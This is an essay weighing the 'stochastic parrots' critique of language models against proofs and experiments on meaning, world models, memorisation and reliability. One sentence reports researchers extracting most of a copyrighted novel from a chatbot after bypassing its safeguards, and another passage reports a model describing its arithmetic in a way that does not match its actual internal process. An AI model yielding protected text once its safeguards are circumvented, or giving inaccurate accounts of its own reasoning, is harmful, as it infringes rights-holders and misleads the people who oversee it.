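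Bender and Koller cite an observation that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and experiments in which toddlers learned a new word from someone who was looking at the object with them but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Television combines words with pictures, so words and pictures together weren't enough for these children. Bender still holds that machines aren't designed to make meaning jointly with anyone. But some learners may not need what a toddler needs to learn a word. Training on human ratings is also a borderline case of learning from text alone. Raters prefer answers that do what the user asked for, so their choices carry some information about what users intend, along with a good deal about which answers merely look good.

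### How much text reveals

The only premise that researchers have tried to settle with proofs is that form provides too little information. One attempt began with the Java example. Programmers often write checks such as *assert x == 3*, which stop a program if the statement is false, and they usually expect these checks to pass. A reader can therefore learn from the code alone which expressions have the same value.

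In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg (the computer scientist who had criticised the parrots paper) and colleagues asked whether unlimited access to such checks would be enough to work out what expressions mean. They proved that it is enough if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in arithmetic. To interpret *2+6*, a learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until a check shows that one equals *2+6*. Any other expression equal to 8 leads to the same string, so the learner can tell which expressions are equivalent.

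The method can fail when an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and his co-authors built a family of programming languages in which a constant, M, is either some whole number or infinity, and the checks show only whether particular numbers are smaller than M. However many numbers are smaller, M could be infinite or just bigger than all of them. They expected English, where words like *she* constantly change reference, to be harder than code. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that models in a related experiment became much worse at reproducing the meanings in an artificial logic language once those meanings depended on context.

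Still, the proof sets a very high standard by requiring the learner to interpret every expression perfectly. A human programmer with only the same checks couldn't find the value of M either.

A later result, about entailment, is more favourable to language models. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) starts from imaginary writers who choose at random among all the sentences they believe. Someone who has written *I have two cats* also believes *I have a cat*, and is exactly as likely to write that next as to repeat the first sentence. But some people who write *I have a cat* have only one, so *I have two cats* follows it less often than a repetition does. One can therefore tell which sentence entails which from the probabilities of sentence pairs.

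Real writers try to say something new without using too many words. For writers who do this perfectly, the authors proved that *x* entails *y* exactly when

p(*xy*) / p(*x*, end) = p(*yy*) / p(*y*, end)

Here p(*xy*) is the probability that a text starts with *x* and then *y*, and p(*x*, end) is the probability that it consists of *x* alone. Roughly, the equation holds when *y* is as redundant after *x* as it is after itself. Language models estimate probabilities of this sort. Estimating them by counting sentences would be impractical. The authors calculated that it would take about as much text as GPT-3's training set for four-word sentences and ten million times as much for ten-word ones, so a model would have to generalise from the sentences it has seen.

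Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models including GPT-2 and Llama 2. It detected entailment well above chance, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. Entailed sentences tended to be more probable, not less. The likely reason is that people repeat and explain themselves. In samples from books, Wikipedia, news and reviews, at least 0.2% to 1.9% of sentences followed from the ones just before, far more than if writers avoided redundancy. The theory was wrong to assume that they do, but the models' probabilities still contained information about entailment.

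A sceptic can accept all of this, because entailment connects sentences with other sentences. A learner could know everything that follows from *I have two cats* and still fail to recognise a cat. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is not H2O but another chemical, XYZ. Before the discovery of chemistry, people on both planets could have written exactly the same texts, yet *water* would have referred to different liquids. So text alone doesn't determine what words refer to. But those people's beliefs didn't determine it either, and it would be strange to conclude that nobody understood the word *water* until chemists analysed the liquid.

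Bender and Koller were therefore right that form doesn't determine everything about meaning. They also conceded that BERT had "probably learned something about meaning", though only an incomplete reflection of it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" omits this concession and makes the harder-to-defend claim that language models "do not have access to meaning".

### Where the dispute stands

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey, taken before most people had used a chatbot, in which about half of natural language processing researchers thought that text alone could give a model some non-trivial understanding of language.

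Bender still made the 2020 argument in a lecture in February 2026, including the octopus example, and titled two of her slides "The meaning is not in the text". She introduced her main subject, dehumanisation, by asking how anyone knows that she isn't a stochastic parrot herself, which is close to Altman's joke. She objects to comparisons of models with Deafblind people for a similar reason, arguing that nobody has shown that models have an inner life and that the comparison demeans people who do.

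In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender described the phrase as "a way to make vivid" the idea that these systems don't understand. That is a fair description, because a metaphor can illustrate the argument about form but can't add to it. She made stronger claims in a 2024 lecture at Harvey Mudd College. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, that is "just by chance", and compared using one to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. This might describe prediction training, which favours the likely next word whether or not it is true, but it doesn't describe a model whose post-training rewarded correct answers.

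Some uses of the phrase are also too broad, since the 2021 definition covers only language models. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term AI does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. In her lecture she complained that using the same name for useful protein-folding models and text generators makes the text generators harder to criticise. By her own account, then, it is a misuse of the phrase to dismiss all of AI as stochastic parrots.

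Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks it is wrong about language models too. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, called it "an insult to people's intelligence" and asked whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were all too credulous to tell competent language from parroting. That is a weak argument against a paper that predicted this reaction from readers. His better argument is that people use language to do things, such as working out what others think, coordinating plans and persuading, and that a system that can do these things has learned language. His five-year-old can't diagram a sentence, but uses language very well. Bender and Koller would reply that using language means conveying intents to real people, so the disagreement is still about whether a model has intents.

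Hendrik Kempt, a philosopher, and Alon Lavie, a computer scientist, think the metaphor suited earlier models but should be dropped for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, test them and correct mistakes. Unlike a parrot, such a model gains information from its own output. Kempt and Lavie also worry that people who picture a parrot will underestimate what these systems can do, and so be more exposed to the risks of using them and less inclined to demand regulation.

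Yet they agree with Bender that the models lack grounding and don't understand in a philosophically demanding sense. They mainly object that the metaphor makes the models sound incapable. The 2021 paper implied something similar when it said that language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". If that is still true, such tasks include far more mathematics and programming than the paper suggested.

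## What experiments on language models show

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" claimed that language models pass tests of understanding without understanding anything. It relied on studies that investigated why models scored well. In one of these, *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) examined BERT. Each item in their test had a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the model had to pick the assumption that made the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim was that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason was that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption was that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one was that they all do.

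Niven and Kao tested BERT on a task that gives a claim and a reason, then asks which of two assumptions makes the reason support the claim. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below people with no training in argument. But it still scored 71% when it saw only the two assumptions. The right assumption contained certain words, especially *not*, more often than the wrong one. Niven and Kao therefore added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which made the other assumption correct, so that every word appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

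As the paper said, BERT had used surface patterns of words. This was a fair reason for scepticism in 2020, but the finding concerns one model from the previous decade. The method of removing those patterns from a test and running it again has remained more useful than the result.

### Copying

Language models do memorise text, sometimes whole books. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave commercial chatbots the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 77% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 96% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%.

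This is close to a worst case, since the book is extremely famous and the researchers were trying to extract it. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni and colleagues (2024) measured copying in ordinary use by asking chatbots for things like letters and tutorials. Up to 15% of the text matched passages on the internet. People given the same tasks copied far less, but most of the chatbots' text matched nothing the researchers could find.

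Mathematics provides a cleaner test, because a proof of an open problem can't be in the training text. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

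Alpöge guided the approach, so Claude didn't do it alone. But *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Claude's suggestions must have been much better than random shuffling of pieces of known proofs until Lean accepted the result. Lean can reject an invalid step, but it doesn't check whether a valid step brings the proof closer to completion. If finding a proof took only 100 choices between two valid steps, and only one sequence worked, blind guessing would need around 2¹⁰⁰ tries, or about 10³⁰. The proof therefore refutes the claim that models only copy, and it is very hard to reconcile with Bender's remark that correct output is "just by chance". It doesn't show that Claude has access to meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, because Lean can check a proof entirely by its form.

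### A board inside the model

In the board game Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. So whether a move is legal depends on the current position, which a list of past moves doesn't show directly.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million Othello games. The moves were random but legal, and the model learned only to predict the next one, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% after. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another model on a set of games that left out one of the four possible opening moves. On games with that opening, its error rate was 0.02%.

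The researchers then tested whether the model kept track of the board. They trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to use the model's internal activations in mid-game to classify each square as empty, black or white. The probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. A probe trained on a model with random parameters misclassified about 26%, so most of the information came from what the Othello model had learned.

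But a probe can find information that a model never uses. The researchers therefore changed the model's internal numbers until the probe's output showed a slightly different board, for example one with a black disc turned white, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. If the model used its internal board, its predictions should now fit the altered position, and they did. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, which could not have appeared in the training data.

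The Othello experiment is good evidence against the claim that a system trained to predict sequences can only use surface patterns, because the network had a world model of the board and used it to predict moves. But Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and the network learned from millions of games. The experiment shows that prediction training can produce a world model, but not that a chatbot has a good model of a more complex setting, such as a hospital.

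### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the inner workings of a commercial chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable stand-in for the model from "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced how these features influenced one another and tested their findings by changing features in the original model.

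In one case Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in *grab it*, and it wrote a second line ending in *rabbit*. Features for *rabbit* and *habit* were already active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. This suggests that Claude, although it writes one token at a time, was not improvising the line and looking for a rhyme only at the end. When the researchers suppressed the *rabbit* feature, Claude wrote a different line ending in *habit*. They also inserted a feature for *green*, and Claude wrote a line that led up to *green*. Across 25 poems, inserting a new word in this way changed the ending as intended about 70% of the time.

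So a system that produces one token at a time can still choose an endpoint and write towards it. This goes beyond surface patterns of words and supports Piantadosi and Hill's guess that models do some implicit planning.

The same study contains a good example of parroting. Claude added 36 and 59 by working out the approximate size of the answer and its last digit in parallel. But when asked how it had done the sum, it described the textbook method of carrying the one. A model's explanation of its own reasoning may therefore be copied from how people explain theirs. The researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

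### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found a model that predicted well without learning the principle behind what it predicted. They trained it on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it became extremely accurate at predicting where a planet would go next. Newton's law of gravitation generates those paths. In its simplest form the law is

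F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where F is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers then gave the model a little extra training to predict the forces. This should have been easy if the model had organised its knowledge around Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. When a program searched for the formula that best fitted them, it found strange expressions that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when it used the true masses and positions.

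The researchers also returned to Othello, giving models a little extra training to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed the right next moves. The models seemed to have learned the distinctions that mattered for prediction and neglected others.

This result doesn't show that the model learned only surface patterns. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, and he certainly had a picture of the solar system. But the experiment does undermine the inference from excellent predictions to knowledge of the underlying laws. A world model can be good enough for the training task and fail on a closely related one.

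### Invented languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", their name for the claim that surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to appear near which others, can explain everything a language model does. They described invented languages to several models without examples of correct output. The correct output looked so unlike ordinary text that familiar patterns would usually lead a model away from it.

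The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen, one of which wrote out its reasoning before answering. Each model attempted each task 50 times. They also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

One group of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English. In one version, the prompt listed the pairs, but the task was to write an ordinary English story. In another, the prompt described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and the task was to write a story in that language. A model that merely echoed its prompt would use the pairs about equally often in both. In GPT-4o's typical story, they made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the first version and 57% in the second. The figures were 0.6% and 71% for OLMo, and 2% and 63% for Qwen with reasoning. Llama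 hardly used the rare pairs in either version, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to every verb and mark it with the ending *-qw*. In a harder version, the extra verb had to be unrelated in meaning to the first. This goes against a strong pattern in English, because writers normally put related words together. All the models still chose less closely related verbs in the harder version, but they marked fewer verbs correctly.

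The hardest tasks required translating between invented systems with 15 or more rules. In one, *-qw* marked the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, so copying the ending would change the meaning. Another required answers that shared no characters with the prompt. On that task, the median similarity to the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and zero for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with reasoning occasionally matched the answer keys exactly.

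Those exact matches are the best evidence in the study. Zimmerman and colleagues also report that every model beat random strings on the easier translation task, but this is weaker evidence, because a model could do so by reusing endings from the prompt in the wrong places. They argue that their results refute the strong hypothesis even for models without post-training. The evidence for this is also weaker, since Llama was the only such model and did worst overall.

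The models also had trouble using familiar skills in unfamiliar forms. Writing a story in rare letter pairs has one main rule, yet most models did worse on it than on the verb tasks, which have two or three rules but allow ordinary English. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models aren't stochastic parrots "but they can act like them".

By "meaning" they meant the content of an instruction, and they made no claim about human-like understanding. Their results are evidence mainly against the claim that models use only surface patterns, but also, to some extent, against the claim that models have no access to meaning. Bender and Koller defined understanding as recovering a speaker's intent from an expression, and following a new instruction seems to require some of that. A critic can reply that the model produces what the person wanted without grasping that anyone wanted it. The critic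 would then need to explain what access to meaning would add, and whether any behaviour could reveal it.

### Right once, but not every time

People often cite silly mistakes as proof that chatbots don't understand anything. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured such mistakes with 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four slight variations, so the researchers could check whether a model answered correctly each time, both on repeats of the same question and across its variations.

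The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several attempts, they could solve every group. But when the researchers required consistent success across attempts and versions, the average fell to 86%. The best model scored 92.4%. Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

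Part of this drop would be expected even if a model's errors were completely random. A model with a 97% chance of being right each time has only a 0.97⁴, or 89%, chance of being right four times in a row. The questions were also chosen because earlier models had failed on them. Each original question had made at least one of five models fail at least once in four attempts, and reviewers had to find such a failure shocking. The scores therefore don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

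Visual perception, rather than language, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. These errors may not reflect a failure to understand the question, since a person with poor eyesight could understand it and still miscount objects.

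People are also inconsistent. *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026) compared people's answers to reasoning problems on a test and a retest. A person's two sets of answers differed about four-fifths as much as the answers of two different people. Those problems were harder than counting mugs, so the comparison doesn't excuse the models' mistakes, but it does show that someone can give different answers on different days and still have understanding.

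Repeated errors of the same kind are more revealing than occasional slips. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), an AI company's account of its new visual test, includes a photograph of a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but Claude Opus 5.5 got this wrong in all three of its attempts, and so did Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Elorian chose its examples for display, so they don't show how common such errors are, but they suggest that these models lack something most people have when they look at a shelf. The errors point to a gap in how the models represent that scene and don't show that they represent nothing at all.

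### Why no experiment here tests intent

The remaining claim is that a language model has no communicative intent and is not accountable for the text it produces. Evidence of a world model can't refute this. The Othello model, for example, tracks the state of the board but isn't trying to tell anyone about the game.

Claude's rhyme comes closer to showing intent, because the model selected an ending and wrote towards it. But a chess program also plans, and its plans aren't messages to its opponent. Researchers could look for internal states that represent a reader's beliefs and steer the text towards changing them. Finding such states would satisfy people who think intent consists only of these, but not those who think it also requires consciousness or caring about the outcome. The experiment couldn't settle that disagreement.

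Accountability depends on people as well as software, so testing a model alone cannot establish it. The proof checker Lean can verify a proof without anyone taking responsibility for it, but no similar checker exists for most of what chatbots write.
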